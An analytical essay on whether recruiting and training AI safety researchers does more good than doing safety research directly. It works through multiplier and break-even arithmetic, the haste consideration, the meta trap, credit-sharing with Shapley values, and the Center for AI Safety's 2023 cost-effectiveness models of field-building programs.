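# Does training AI safety researchers beat doing the research? Multiplier arguments and cost-effectiveness models

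## The multiplier argument and the premises it needs

AI safety is the effort to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Direct work means doing the research or policy work oneself, such as running experiments on AI models, testing them for dangerous abilities, or drafting rules for the companies that build them. The field is small, with about 1,100 full-time equivalents according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). That estimate is probably too low, because McAleese worked largely from the team pages and published output of known organizations and could easily miss people who work on safety only part-time.

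Field-building, which some funders call capacity-building, means recruiting, training and connecting the people who do that work. *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes among its examples fellowships such as MATS, which places newcomers with research mentors, as well as online courses, student groups, shared offices and videos for a general audience. 80,000 Hours also counts its own advising as field-building. A person who could do either kind of work well has to decide how to divide their time, and there is a simple argument for usually choosing recruiting.

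Asya Bergal, who makes capacity-building grants at Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, gave a short version of the multiplier argument in March 2026 in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Suppose someone can spend a little time on direct work, or spend the same time getting an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of the friend's life. The second option adds a whole extra career, and so multiplies the person's lifetime impact "by almost a factor of 2". Bergal calls this the naive case. Whether it holds depends on how good the forgone direct work would have been and on how easily one can win over people of similar talent. For the second premise, Bergal cites surveys of people in the field. For the first, Bergal admits to having no rigorous method of comparison and instead offers the intuition that many recent hires at the larger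 safety organizations could found a field-building organization, or join one early, and would do more good that way.

### Where recruiting breaks even

Some arithmetic helps here. The numbers are illustrations, chosen to make the structure visible.

Suppose a researcher with a 40-year career spends one year trying to recruit a friend of the same age. The researcher gives up 1 year of research for an expected gain of 40 × p × q years, where p is the added chance that the friend joins and q is the quality of the friend's work relative to the researcher's own. If p and q are both 1, the two people produce 39 + 40 = 79 years of work instead of 40, which is Bergal's factor of almost 2. Recruiting adds more research than it takes away whenever p × q exceeds 1/40, or 2.5%. A one-in-eight chance of recruiting someone a fifth as good just reaches that threshold. Put this way, the argument looks close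 to unbeatable, because most people who spent a full year trying could probably exceed 2.5%.

But most of those 40 years are far in the future, and research on AI risk may be worth much less by then. Suppose it loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, the rate that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, used in its 2023 models. A year of work is then worth 1 now, 0.8 next year and 0.64 the year after, so a 40-year career starting today is worth only about 5 years of work done now. A friend who starts a year from now contributes about 4. The gain falls to roughly 4 × p × q, and the hurdle rises to about 25%, ten times what it was. Even if the friend is equally talented and certain to join, recruiting them multiplies one's impact by only 1.6 (8 present-day years against 5). If the friend also needs training and starts useful work only after three years, the hurdle is about 39%.

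Some would discount less steeply. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, and reasons that a project needing five years to produce results keeps 80% of its value. At a constant rate, that risk would be a little over 4% a year, and the hurdle would be between 5% and 6%. Ord adds that AI safety is likely more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable now and favors a steeper discount. In some cases this effect is larger than the risk of finishing too late. The hurdle could therefore be 5% or 25% on assumptions that informed people hold, and a fair amount of the disagreement about multipliers may be disagreement about this one rate.

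The same issue came up under Bergal's post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter guessed that perhaps half of those who start on AI safety in the next year will forever lag behind AI systems in research ability, and would already put less effort into the early stages of recruitment. Bergal answered a related question about short timelines by saying that newcomers often do useful work within a year, even some university students, and that the concern bites mainly on outreach to high-school students. That reply deals with slow training. It does less about the commenter's worry, which is that the newcomers' research could lose its value soon after they arrive. (The commenter granted that policy and communications work is much less exposed.)

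The calculation so far gives no value to what the friend would have done otherwise, which is rarely right. Let a be the value of a year of that alternative, on the same scale as q. The gain becomes 40 × p × (q − a), or 4 × p × (q − a) with the 20% discount. If the friend is an equal and the alternative is half as valuable, the added chance of joining has to exceed 5% without the discount and 50% with it. A commenter made this point about people with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless, saying that advocates of AI safety seem happy to redirect them regardless of skill or background.

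The friend might also have joined anyway, a little later. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that a grant and a fellowship jumpstarted Hazell's career, but that Hazell would probably have found a way into the field eventually. Bringing an equal forward by two years is worth 2 years out of a possible 40 if nothing is discounted. At 20% a year it is worth about 1.4 out of a possible 4, which is more than a third. Steep discounting hurts the multiplier argument overall, then, but it softens the complaint that recruiters merely speed people up. (When several programs helped the same person, they also have to share the credit, which is a separate problem.)

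Much of the judgment is in estimating q. 80,000 Hours stresses that talent is heavy-tailed, meaning that the best people produce far more than their peers, and treats this as a reason to recruit, since one excellent person justifies a lot of effort. It is equally a reason for an excellent researcher to keep doing research. At the 20% discount, someone whose typical recruit is a tenth as productive as they are would need to bring in two and a half extra people with a year's work to break even. A mediocre researcher who is good at organizing could break even by bringing in a fraction of one.

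Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field needs "multiplicative capacity, not just marginal hires", and declared an obvious conflict of interest. One reader replied that multipliers are "difficult to get and easy to overestimate", because recruits move from the right problem to an easier, useless one. If the reader is right, q is tiny for many recruits. It is negative for those who end up speeding the development of dangerous AI. Bergal accepts that field-building can do this kind of harm but judges, again as a personal best guess, that the good has substantially outweighed it.

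### The haste consideration

The argument predates most of the field. Matt Wage made a bolder version of it in 2012, in an 80,000 Hours blog post called *The haste consideration*. He was writing for effective altruists, people who devote much of their lives to doing as much good as they can, and guessed that most of them, if they were strategic, could recruit one person at least as effective as themselves in under two years. In one possible world, you do nothing altruistic for two years and then spend the rest of your life improving the world. In another, you spend those two years recruiting someone at least as effective as you, who would otherwise have done nothing altruistic, and then stop for good. The second world is at least as good as the first, because your recruit does at least as much as you would have done. Wage concluded that the next two years are plausibly worth more than all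 the years after them.

An obvious reply is that in the first world you might go on to convince ten people. Wage answered that your recruit, being at least as good as you, will then do something at least as good as that. This is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the stipulations, which amount to setting p at 1, q at 1 or more, and the value of the friend's alternative at zero.

Brian Tomasik, in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, restated the idea as a rate of return. If it takes N years to create another person like yourself, the annual return r on recruiting satisfies

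(1 + r)^N = 2.

For N = 2 that gives r = √2 − 1, or about 41% a year, far above stock market returns. Tomasik thought it too good to be true. Growth of this sort follows an S-curve, so an early start mostly brings the plateau forward. In Tomasik's example, a quantity runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36, 46 and then stays at 50 until history ends after 23 periods. The total is 884. If the series skips the first step, it starts at 2, spends one more period at 50, and totals 933. Someone living through the early periods would see a return of nearly 100%, but the return over the whole history is 5.5%.

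Tomasik considered even the S-curve generous, since most past social movements have shrunk or died. Haste reasoning also gives a result that is hard to believe when applied to the past. If an activist movement in the 1970s was growing by 50% a year, the reasoning implies that a year of one person's work in 1975 was worth more than 190,000 such years in 2005.

The one exception is the case at issue here. If artificial general intelligence arrives and locks in whatever values then prevail, influence counts only up to that date. Tomasik says that if the movement is still growing steeply at that point, starting a year or two earlier would make a real difference and the naive reasoning may be roughly right. A near deadline therefore weakens the multiplier argument by making the distant years of a recruit's career worthless, but also strengthens it by making the plateau in the movement's growth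 irrelevant.

By 2021 the haste consideration had few defenders left. Ryan Carey, who had recruited for effective altruism as a student, gave three reasons for its failure in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* (2021):

- Growth levels off once an idea has reached the people susceptible to it. Effective altruism grew by more than 50% a year around 2010 and by about 10% a year in 2018–2020, and Carey had seen similar patterns in AI safety.
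- Recruits do not update with the recruiter. They join for one set of priorities and complain when the leaders move to another.
- One person's returns fall. Best friends are easier to recruit than other friends, who are easier than friends of friends. Carey's early recruiting seemed to have done more good than Carey's direct work, and the later recruiting less.

Carey withdrew the second reason as an objection to haste after a commenter worked through an example. Suppose a year of recruiting yields two years of other people's work on a cause. Five years later, the recruiter finds a cause ten times better, and only a quarter of the recruits switch to it. That leaves six months of work on the better cause, which is still worth five years on the old one. Carey still thought recruitment was a poor way to handle uncertainty, because recruits change their minds so little and recruiters give up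 time they could have spent thinking.

The first reason is the serious one, and for AI safety the evidence on it is mixed. McAleese found that exponential growth of 21% a year best fitted the number of technical safety staff up to 2025, with no sign of a plateau. But the method is crude, because it assigns each organization its present headcount for every year since its founding. The curve therefore reflects when organizations began more than how they grew. Headcount growth also does not isolate the effect of recruiting, since public interest in AI was rising over the same years.

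Carey gave moderate advice, suggesting that the right amount of recruiting might be one full-time month for some students and a full-time year for others. That fits the arithmetic above quite well if p falls with each friend a student approaches.

### If everyone recruits

Another objection is that the reasoning seems never to stop. If recruiting a researcher beats doing research, then recruiting a recruiter should beat recruiting a researcher, and in the end nobody does any research. Peter Hurford, who funded such projects, wrote the best-known version of this objection in 2015, calling it the "meta trap" ("meta" is effective altruism's term for work on the movement itself). Hurford also worried that each added layer (a staff member finds mentors, who advise student groups, which recruit donors) gives the plan another way to fail, and that the extra risk may outweigh the extra leverage.

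Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours replied in *Why we need more meta* (2015) that what mattered was the present balance between meta and direct work, since nobody was proposing a movement made up entirely of recruiters. Todd estimated that effective altruism spent under 5% of its resources on meta work and guessed that the best share was 10–20%. Hurford aimed to split donations evenly between meta and direct work and had hoped the movement would follow this example, which by Todd's figures would have meant a tenfold expansion of meta work. They disagreed partly because they used the term differently. Hurford meant the promotion of effective altruism in the abstract, while Todd also counted research into priorities and marketing for particular causes.

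Todd added that individuals should not copy the ideal split themselves. Someone who thinks meta work should be 10–20% of the total, and sees that it is lower, should put most of their own effort into meta work until the gap closes. The multiplier argument can therefore hold at the margin and fail as a rule for everyone. The value of p falls as more people recruit from the same pool, because the tenth organizer at a university meets students who have already said no, whereas the first meets students nobody has approached. Each researcher who leaves to recruit also makes the next hour of research scarcer and probably more valuable. Everyone can follow the rule "recruit if your own p × q exceeds the hurdle", because it stops applying as people follow it, but they cannot all follow "recruiting beats research".

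A deadline also ends the regress. Suppose, as Wage does, that it takes two years of effort to produce one equally productive researcher, and that research stops mattering after T years. A person who does research throughout contributes T years of it. A person who recruits first and then works alongside the recruit adds 2 × (T − 2) years of research, counting both people's work, which is more only if T is above 4. If finding and training the recruit takes one year, T only has to be above 2. Every chain of recruiters therefore has a last date for switching to research. Hurford quoted with approval the objection that a movement built purely for growth would not manage to make that switch.

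Ord had drawn up something like a timetable in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). An early hour of movement-building could yield a hundred later hours, while specific research done too soon might have less than a tenth of its later value, because it could so easily address the wrong problem. Ord's recommendation was more meta-level work over the following decade and more research on specific risks in the decades after that. The decade ended in 2024. Ord was also assuming 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI arrived, and now gives 2038 as a median date for transformative AI, so the old schedule would favour research more strongly today than when Ord wrote it. (Ord still thinks that people in the field underrate work that needs five or more years to pay off, and the training of students is on the list of examples.)

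People who work in field-building mostly report a current shortage of field-builders. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by two field-building organizations that programs will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows of other kinds. One policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, but when its host tried to hire someone to help run it, only a few qualified people applied. The people reporting this shortage have a stake in the matter. The shortage is more of people than of money. Bergal's team, which makes up a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking staff, gave away over $150 million in 2025.

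### Research that recruits

All of this also wrongly assumes that a year of research brings nobody new into the field. 80,000 Hours notes that an academic can spend most of the week on research and still train dozens of students, and that SB-1047, a contested California bill on AI safety, probably introduced many policymakers to the subject. For someone exceptional at direct work who cares about mentoring, that work may be the best way to build the field. Ord made a related point that early research can give a subject the academic standing that attracts others, and that a movement would find it very hard to keep going without such research.

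A year of research might also bring in an equally good researcher. The break-even calculation should therefore subtract the probability of that from the probability that a year of training would bring one in, and the difference must exceed the break-even threshold. For a well-known researcher with students, the difference could be small or even negative.

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told Bergal that MATS and Redwood represented two philosophies for getting more safety research done. Shlegeris said it was very unclear which was better, but that MATS was "at the very least competitive", and encourages Redwood's staff to do field-building alongside their research. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed with Bergal that the field does too little capacity-building, but emphasized the role of existing researchers. Greenblatt regards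 research and capacity-building as complementary, and thinks researchers should spend a larger fraction of their time bringing in and helping others.

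## How credit for one new researcher is counted

In the break-even arithmetic, p was the added chance that a friend joins because of one recruiter. A newcomer to AI safety often meets several programs on the way in, however, and each program can work out its own p and report it. Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes the usual definition behind such reports as

counterfactual impact of an agent = value of the world with the agent − value of the world without the agent.

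Suppose a student group gets an undergraduate interested in AI safety, a course teaches the basics, and a fellowship supplies a mentor and a first project. If any one of the three were missing, the student would go into some other line of work. The fellowship's counterfactual impact is therefore one researcher, because there would be one fewer without it. The same is true of the student group and the course. Each figure is correct, but adding them up is double counting, because it gives a total of three researchers when there is only one.

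The sum of counterfactual impacts can also be too low. Suppose the student needs only a course to become a researcher, and either of two courses would do. If one didn't exist, the student would take the other, so each course has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though there would be no researcher if neither existed. Sempere's example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each invented, so the world would have had it even if one of them hadn't.

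The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, always adds up to the total. Imagine the parties arriving one at a time, and note how much each adds on arrival. A party's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every possible order. In symbols, for n parties,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where v(S) is what a set of parties S achieves by itself and the sum runs over every set that leaves out party i.

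Three programs can be added in six orders. When all three are needed, the researcher appears only once the last is added. Each program is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3 of the credit. With the two interchangeable courses, the first one added produces the researcher and the other adds nothing. Each course is first in half the orders, so each gets 1/2. If the student needs the student group and either one of the courses, the group gets 2/3 and each course gets 1/6.

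### When every program looks worthwhile

Suppose the researcher's work is worth $100,000 and each of the three indispensable programs spends $40,000. Each program can truthfully report $100,000 of value for $40,000, a ratio of 2.5 to 1, but together they have spent $120,000 and lost $20,000. Shapley values would have shown this loss, since each program's share of the value is about $33,000, less than it spent.

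Joey Savoie of Charity Science, a nonprofit that helped to start new charities, raised this problem for effective altruism in 2018. In his example, a donor hears of the movement from Charity Science, reads the blogs of two organizations that promote giving pledges, signs both pledges, and gives $1,000 through the charity evaluator GiveWell. If the four organizations spent $500 each, each can claim to have raised $2 for every $1 it spent, even though together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. The same problem arises with talent. The founders of a charity called Fortify Health were obviously necessary to it, but both thought Charity Science's support had been necessary too, and the early donors could make a similar claim.

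Savoie had no complete solution, but he wanted organizations to publish the data and methods behind their impact claims and to agree on consistent methods. He thought the real answer was independent evaluation, which could take months or years of full-time work. He cited the example of the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where separate groups estimated deaths from different diseases. In one country, the estimates for the top four causes of death alone added up to more than 100% of all deaths. A new project outside the organization, the Global Burden of Disease Study, eventually produced consistent figures.

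John Halstead, a researcher at the donor-advice charity Founders Pledge, replied that there was no paradox. The fellowship's impact is found by comparing the actual world with one that lacks only the fellowship, and the joint impact of all three programs by comparing it with one that lacks all three. The individual impacts need not sum to the joint impact, because the comparisons are different. Adding them would mean imagining a world in which the course does not exist and yet also carries on as it would have without the fellowship. On Halstead's view, the mistake is adding the impacts, and each party may still be deciding correctly. That seems right as far as it goes. If the group and the course are going to spend their $80,000 regardless, the fellowship's $40,000 does buy $100,000 of research, and withholding it would waste the $80,000.

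Halstead warned that in the world without an agent, the others do what they *would have done*, which may differ from what they did. Suppose the student group moves first, and its success draws in $80,000 from the course and the fellowship that would otherwise have done $80,000 of good elsewhere. The group's counterfactual impact is only $20,000, for a cost of $40,000, so it should not go ahead. The loss therefore arises when each program treats the other two's spending as fixed. Critics in the comments accepted that a full calculation would catch this, but doubted that organizations make one.

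### The case for Shapley values, and the objections

Sempere argued that people should maximize Shapley value instead. In an example borrowed from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund project P, which costs $2,000 and yields 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that yields 10. Each has a counterfactual impact of 15 from funding P and 10 from funding a separate project, so if both maximize counterfactual impact, they choose P and produce 15 units in total instead of 20. The Shapley value of contributing to P is only 7.5 for each of them, so if they maximize Shapley value, they fund the separate projects.

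The Shapley value is the only way to divide credit that meets four plausible conditions: the credits sum to the total, interchangeable parties get equal credit, a party that never adds anything gets none, and the credit for two pieces of work together is the sum of the credit for each.

In one of Sempere's applications, an organization has a post worth 100 units and three equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organization's counterfactual impact is 100 and each applicant's is zero, while their Shapley values are 75 for the organization and about 8.3 for each applicant. On both measures, if research posts are scarcer than people who could fill them, most of the credit goes to whoever created the post and very little to whoever trained one more applicant.

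Shapley values can recommend the worse option when they are used to guide decisions. Suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 toward P. Alice can now complete it and produce 15 units, or fund her own project and produce 10. A simple Shapley calculation still credits her with only 7.5 units for P, so it recommends her own project, even though completing P would produce 5 more units. Defenders can reply that Bob's payment is now part of the background, and that only people whose decisions are still open should count as players. That fixes the example, but it makes the calculation counterfactual again. Another reply is that funders interact repeatedly and adjust their giving to each other's, so few decisions are truly closed.

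Redundancy is harder to handle. A commenter imagined a donor with $5,000 choosing between two programs. One saves three lives, but another donor is 99.9% certain to fund it anyway. The other saves one life and has no other backer. A naive Shapley calculation credits the donor with 1.5 lives for funding the first program and one life for funding the second. This example counts against Sempere's informal proof that people who each maximize Shapley value per dollar will maximize total value per dollar. By the same logic, someone who opens a third course when two adequate ones already exist gets credit for a third of a researcher, even though the new course adds no researchers.

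The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against a simpler version of credit-sharing in 1984. If two people jointly save two lives, and neither could have saved anyone alone, Parfit held that each should count two lives, not one. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post that restates Parfit's arguments, calls them decisive. They are strong arguments about what each person's action changes, but they don't settle how to divide a reward.

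Shapley values also depend on who counts as one party. If the fellowship is split into a mentoring organization and a housing organization, both necessary, four parties get 1/4 each. The fellowship's side then gets half the credit instead of a third for the same work. Sempere found the same effect in an invented vaccination campaign. A charity that sends reminders spends $0.40 per vaccination credited to it if the government counts as one agent, and $2.20 if it counts as ten necessary agencies. Sempere's follow-up, *Shapley values II* (2020), outlines an impossibility theorem, similar to Arrow's theorem about voting, that every rule for dividing credit has some unsatisfactory feature.

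### Other people's time

All these calculations assume a complete list of costs. Shah (2016), in *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, described the same kind of double counting as Savoie, with five organizations spending $5,000 to produce $2,000 of value. In the comments, Shah added that meta organizations consistently ignore the time other people put in. One project to seed local effective altruism groups reported $187 to $1,270 of value per hour of staff time. Its purpose was to get other people to run groups, but it didn't count their hours as a cost. Guessing 20 hours per group, Shah put the corrected range at $167 to $890.

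80,000 Hours suggested in a reply that organizers might be giving up little by this measure, because much of their time seemed to come out of leisure or other student activities. Shah strongly disagreed. A former organizer who had spent about ten hours a week on a group said the time would otherwise have gone to another class, paid teaching, or research with a professor.

80,000 Hours also argued that surveys can miss impact. Suppose its workshop raises three people's chances of taking a pledge by ten percentage points each, from 10%, 80% and 90%. The person who started at 90% pledges, but says that a later talk by another organization would have persuaded them anyway. The person who started at 80% pledges after that talk and credits it. The workshop gets no credit for the 30 percentage points it added in total. Shah replied that this is bound to happen when effects are so small. But if a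 local group has brought someone to a 30% chance and a workshop then persuades them to pledge on the spot, both will probably claim most of the credit.

80,000 Hours and Shah moved closer to agreement. 80,000 Hours thought organizations' claims were unlikely to add up to much more than 100% of the credit, so a further correction for double counting mattered little. Shah agreed, but pointed out that this was partly luck, because undercounting in one place offset double counting in another.

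The complaint about time has held up better. Looking back in 2021, Shah thought it had become stronger, citing people working on the AI safety "pipeline" who often asked for an hour or two of Shah's time. It is hard to argue that little is lost by giving up this time, because mentors would often otherwise be doing the research that field-building is meant to increase. If the fellowship in the running example also takes 200 hours from a researcher whose work is worth $100 an hour, the joint loss doubles to $40,000.

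### Correcting a multiplier in practice

Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge 10% of their income to effective charities, has published a method organizations can use to correct their own claims. *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations v0.1* (Aidan Whitfield, 2025) starts with recorded donations and multiplies them by three factors, which adjust for errors in the records, the share that would not have happened without the organization, and the effectiveness of the recipients. It then subtracts what the staff could have contributed in other jobs and divides the remainder by the organization's spending to get the multiplier. The same steps can be applied to research, although research is harder to count than donations.

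If an organization spends $100,000, all on salaries, and records $1 million in donations, its raw multiplier is 10. Suppose the records are accurate and all the recipients are effective. Giving What We Can's best guess for 2020–2022 was that 30% of its pledgers' donations were counterfactual, and applying that rate leaves $300,000. The toolkit's standard assumption is that staff could earn twice as much elsewhere and would donate half, which removes another $100,000 and lowers the multiplier to 2. With the conservative values (17% counterfactual, and staff who could earn four times as much), the multiplier is −0.3, which implies that the organization should close.

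The counterfactual share matters most, and it comes largely from asking donors what they would have done otherwise. Whitfield recommends weighting the answers by donation size, because some organizations find that large donors are less likely to credit them, and suggests asking donors who else deserves credit. The estimates still depend a lot on judgment, as an outside evaluation of Giving What We Can by the research group CEARCH shows. Giving What We Can adjusted recorded pledge donations up to 127% and put the counterfactual share at 30%, while CEARCH adjusted them down to 78% and put the share at 50%. Multiplying the two figures gives almost the same result, 38% of recorded donations for Giving What We Can and 39% for CEARCH.

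Later in the year, Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimated a multiplier of 6, or 0.9 on conservative assumptions. The estimate for 2020–2022 had been 30. Slower growth in pledges and higher costs explain most of the fall, but changes of method contributed, including the exclusion of very large donors on whom surveys found little or no influence. The average pledger gives about $100,000 over a lifetime, of which Whitfield attributes $15,000 to the organization. To avoid double counting, whoever recruits the pledger may claim $10,000 of this, and Giving What We Can claims the other $5,000 for looking after the pledge. (For 2025 the multiplier was 7, according to Giving What We Can's *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation executive summary*.)

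That split does not extend to other organizations. If a donor would have given nothing without both Giving What We Can and GiveWell, Whitfield counts the whole donation so that the organization has an incentive to work with that donor, choosing "usefulness over 'correct' attribution". The evaluation also leaves out volunteers' time, on the assumption that volunteers gain skills worth about as much, and Shah's complaint would apply to this too.

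### Which rule for which decision

Someone choosing between running the fellowship and doing research should use counterfactual impact if the student group and the course will continue either way. The p in the break-even calculation is already counterfactual, so there is no need to divide it by three because other programs claim the same recruit. The overlap is still a reason to ask what those programs would do, and whom else they would help, if the fellowship did not exist.

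Someone who funds all three programs can ignore credit and compare $100,000 of research with $120,000 of costs. A large funder such as Coefficient Giving may often be in this position. A commenter on Savoie's post pointed out that a smaller donor can be too, if the other two programs will go ahead only when the donor pays for the third. The donor's decision then determines whether all three programs' money is spent, so the same comparison applies.

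Shares of credit are most useful after the fact, for rewarding programs or judging their records. The Shapley value credits two interchangeable courses with half a researcher each, which is a reasonable way to reward past work but would mislead anyone deciding whether to open a third course. Few programs could calculate it for a real career, and some use a flat share, such as the 10% that the course provider BlueDot has assumed. Asking programs for their own estimates may be no better. When Founders Pledge asked policy groups how much credit they deserved for a change in the law, they gave answers like "40%", and Halstead could not tell what this meant. Asking when the change would have happened without them worked better.

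## The Center for AI Safety's 2023 models

Rules for dividing credit don't determine how much a new researcher is worth compared with research done today. In July 2023, the Center for AI Safety tried to measure both on a common scale in the post *Modeling the impact of AI safety field-building programs* and two companion posts, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*. The center had commissioned the models to help it choose between programs. It released the code and invited people who disagreed to propose their own models, but warned that the assumptions were "first-pass guesses" and that it did not necessarily endorse every figure.

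The posts record what one organization thought in mid-2023, and the center has given no public sign of revising the models since. The code repository, *AI safety cost-effectiveness*, has three commits and no releases. The center's annual reviews, *AISN #28* (2023) and *AISN #45* (2024), report the numbers of papers, course participants and event attendees but don't mention the models. One reader asked whether the results had changed the center's choice of programs, and seems to have received no answer.

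### The quality-adjusted research year

A quality-adjusted research year, or QARY, is a year of research (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, working now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. (Researchers in that field try to build AI models that deliberately misleading inputs cannot fool.)

Three exchange rates convert other work into this unit. Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of work by a given type of researcher relative to an hour by a research scientist. The center set it at 10 for professors and 0.1 for engineers and PhD students. Ability compares a stronger or weaker researcher with an average one. Research relevance compares an hour on a given topic with an hour on adversarial robustness. The center set it at 10 for research on trojans, which are hidden behaviors planted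 in a model.

For each participant in a program, the center then adds up a career:

QARYs = ∫₀⁶⁰ (labor × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt.

The integral runs over the 60 years after the program starts. The benefit is its value with the program minus its value without it, summed over participants. Cost-effectiveness is this benefit divided by the cost in millions of dollars. As with q − a in the break-even arithmetic, a student who would have done equally good safety research anyway adds nothing to the benefit.

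The center's simplest example is a $200,000 program for 10 undergraduates. They graduate in two years and work until year 60. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and the program moves them to adversarial robustness from topics of no relevance. There is no discounting, and nobody leaves the field. Each student yields 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the program yields 11.6, or 58 per $1 million. At the center's usual 20% annual discount, with nothing else changed, the program yields about 3 per $1 million.

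### The results

The center evaluated four programs for students and three for professionals. It compared them with two baseline programs, each of which pays one researcher to work on trojans.

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (10 days, for high-school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars, or MLSS (summer course for undergraduates) | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
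| *Baseline: a PhD student for five years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| *Baseline: a research scientist for one year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (prize competition) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
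| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The center wrote that student groups and stipends compare favorably with the baselines, but on these numbers the student group beats only the PhD student. Sam Holton of Arb Research later put AI Safety Camp, a program for new researchers, at roughly 75 on the same scale.

The center built each estimate in stages, and the last stage greatly reduces the one for Atlas. At 1.16 QARYs per student, as in the simple example, Atlas yields 130 QARYs, which implies about 110 students at around $80,000 each. Accounting for the students' chances of reaching each kind of research job raises the total to 350. Adjusting for their ability and the relevance of their topics, mostly the latter, raises it to 3,100. The total then drops to 43 when the center accounts for low productivity early in a career, people leaving AI, and the 20% discount.

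The last stage cuts Atlas the most, about 70-fold, because its high-school students start research so late. At a 20% annual discount rate, 50 years of research that begins ten years from now is worth about half a year of research today. The stage cuts stipends and MLSS about 50-fold, and the student group only about 20-fold because some of its members are already PhD students.

The Atlas estimate deserves extra caution. Atlas's organizers were too busy to discuss the inputs, so the center leaned toward optimism where it was unsure. The model also leaves out Atlas's aims beyond technical research. The student group is a composite of several real groups.

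### How one year of research becomes 84

One reader was puzzled that a single year of funding could be worth more than 80 years of research. The center's hypothetical scientist has ten times the average ability, and the funding moves the scientist from a topic with a relevance of 0 to trojans, which have a relevance of 10. Multiplying ability by relevance gives 100 QARYs for the year. Discounting within the year lowers this to just under 90, and productivity slightly below the scientist's peak lowers it to 84. The PhD student has the same ability, but is only about half as productive as at the peak of a career and counts for a tenth as much per hour, so five years of the student's work come to 8.7 QARYs.

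Another reader searched the public parameter files for the tenfold ability, found that every ability setting was 1, and asked where the 10 was. Nobody seems to have replied. The published figure must include the factor of 10, because without it the scientist's year would be worth 8.4.

This assumption matters a lot for the student programs. If the scientist has average ability, the baseline falls to 17 per $1 million. The student group is then eight times as cost-effective as the baseline, and even MLSS, which the center had already discontinued, is slightly more cost-effective than the baseline.

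Other assumptions lower the estimated value of direct work. The center assumed that the scientist's benefit ends with the funding, while people who attend a conference event go on doing slightly different research for many years. If the grant moved the scientist to trojan research permanently, the baseline would rise about fivefold, to roughly 850. Stipends and the Trojan Detection Challenge would then fall below it.

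The choice of topic has a similar effect. The center considered power aversion 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and it gave a hypothetical prize for research on power aversion a score of 9,900. Paying the same scientist to work on power aversion for a year would score about 1,700, five times as much as the stipends. With both changes, the baseline reaches about 8,500, and only the social scores higher in the table.

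So the stipends' twofold lead means little, because one reasonable change of assumption can reverse it. The social's roughly 170-fold lead is much harder to remove by changing the baseline, but its credibility depends on what happened to the people who attended.

### The $5,200 social

Cheap events do well in these models mainly because they reach so many people. The social event cost about $15 per attendee, compared with $500,000 for the scientist. To match the scientist baseline, it needed to produce only about 0.003 QARYs per attendee, which is less than six hours of an average scientist's work on adversarial robustness.

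The center's estimate was far higher. A reader who ran the code got about 310 attendees and 0.5 QARYs per attendee, and was surprised that a social could do so much. The center's very rough count of attendees included anyone who stayed longer than five minutes. The reader traced the benefit to a rise in the average relevance of attendees' research from 0.206 to 0.257, or about 25%.

The 0.5 comes from multiplying three estimates. Relevance rises by about 0.05, the average attendee counts as 2.2 scientists because so many are professors, and the effect lasts a little over 4 discounted years. At a 20% discount rate, an entire career comes to only about 4.5 discounted years, so the center was in effect assuming that the social's influence hardly fades. Even if the influence lasted only a year, the social would score about 6,000, still 35 times the baseline.

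The rise in relevance is the weaker assumption. The code gives each of 400 people a gain of 0.05, which is equivalent to a one-in-five chance that one of them moves permanently to a topic with a relevance of 100. Stated that way, the estimate is not absurd. But it would be very hard to tell by watching a social whether the chance was one in five or one in a thousand, and at one in a thousand the social scores slightly below the scientist baseline.

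The center estimated these effects by asking practitioners which topics participants worked on before and after each program, adjusting the answers for consistency, and weighting the topics by its own view of their relevance. It conceded in a footnote that this was "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter", and recommended comparing participants' research records before and after a program with those of a control group.

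The models assume small changes. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, the center guessed that half of the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered would have been working on trojans anyway, at a relevance of 10, and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. It then supposed that the challenge moved 2% of their later research to trojans, which raises the average to 5.15. The data could hardly rule out a shift of 0.2% or 10%. The center itself says that plausible views about relevance can differ enough to change the results by three orders of magnitude.

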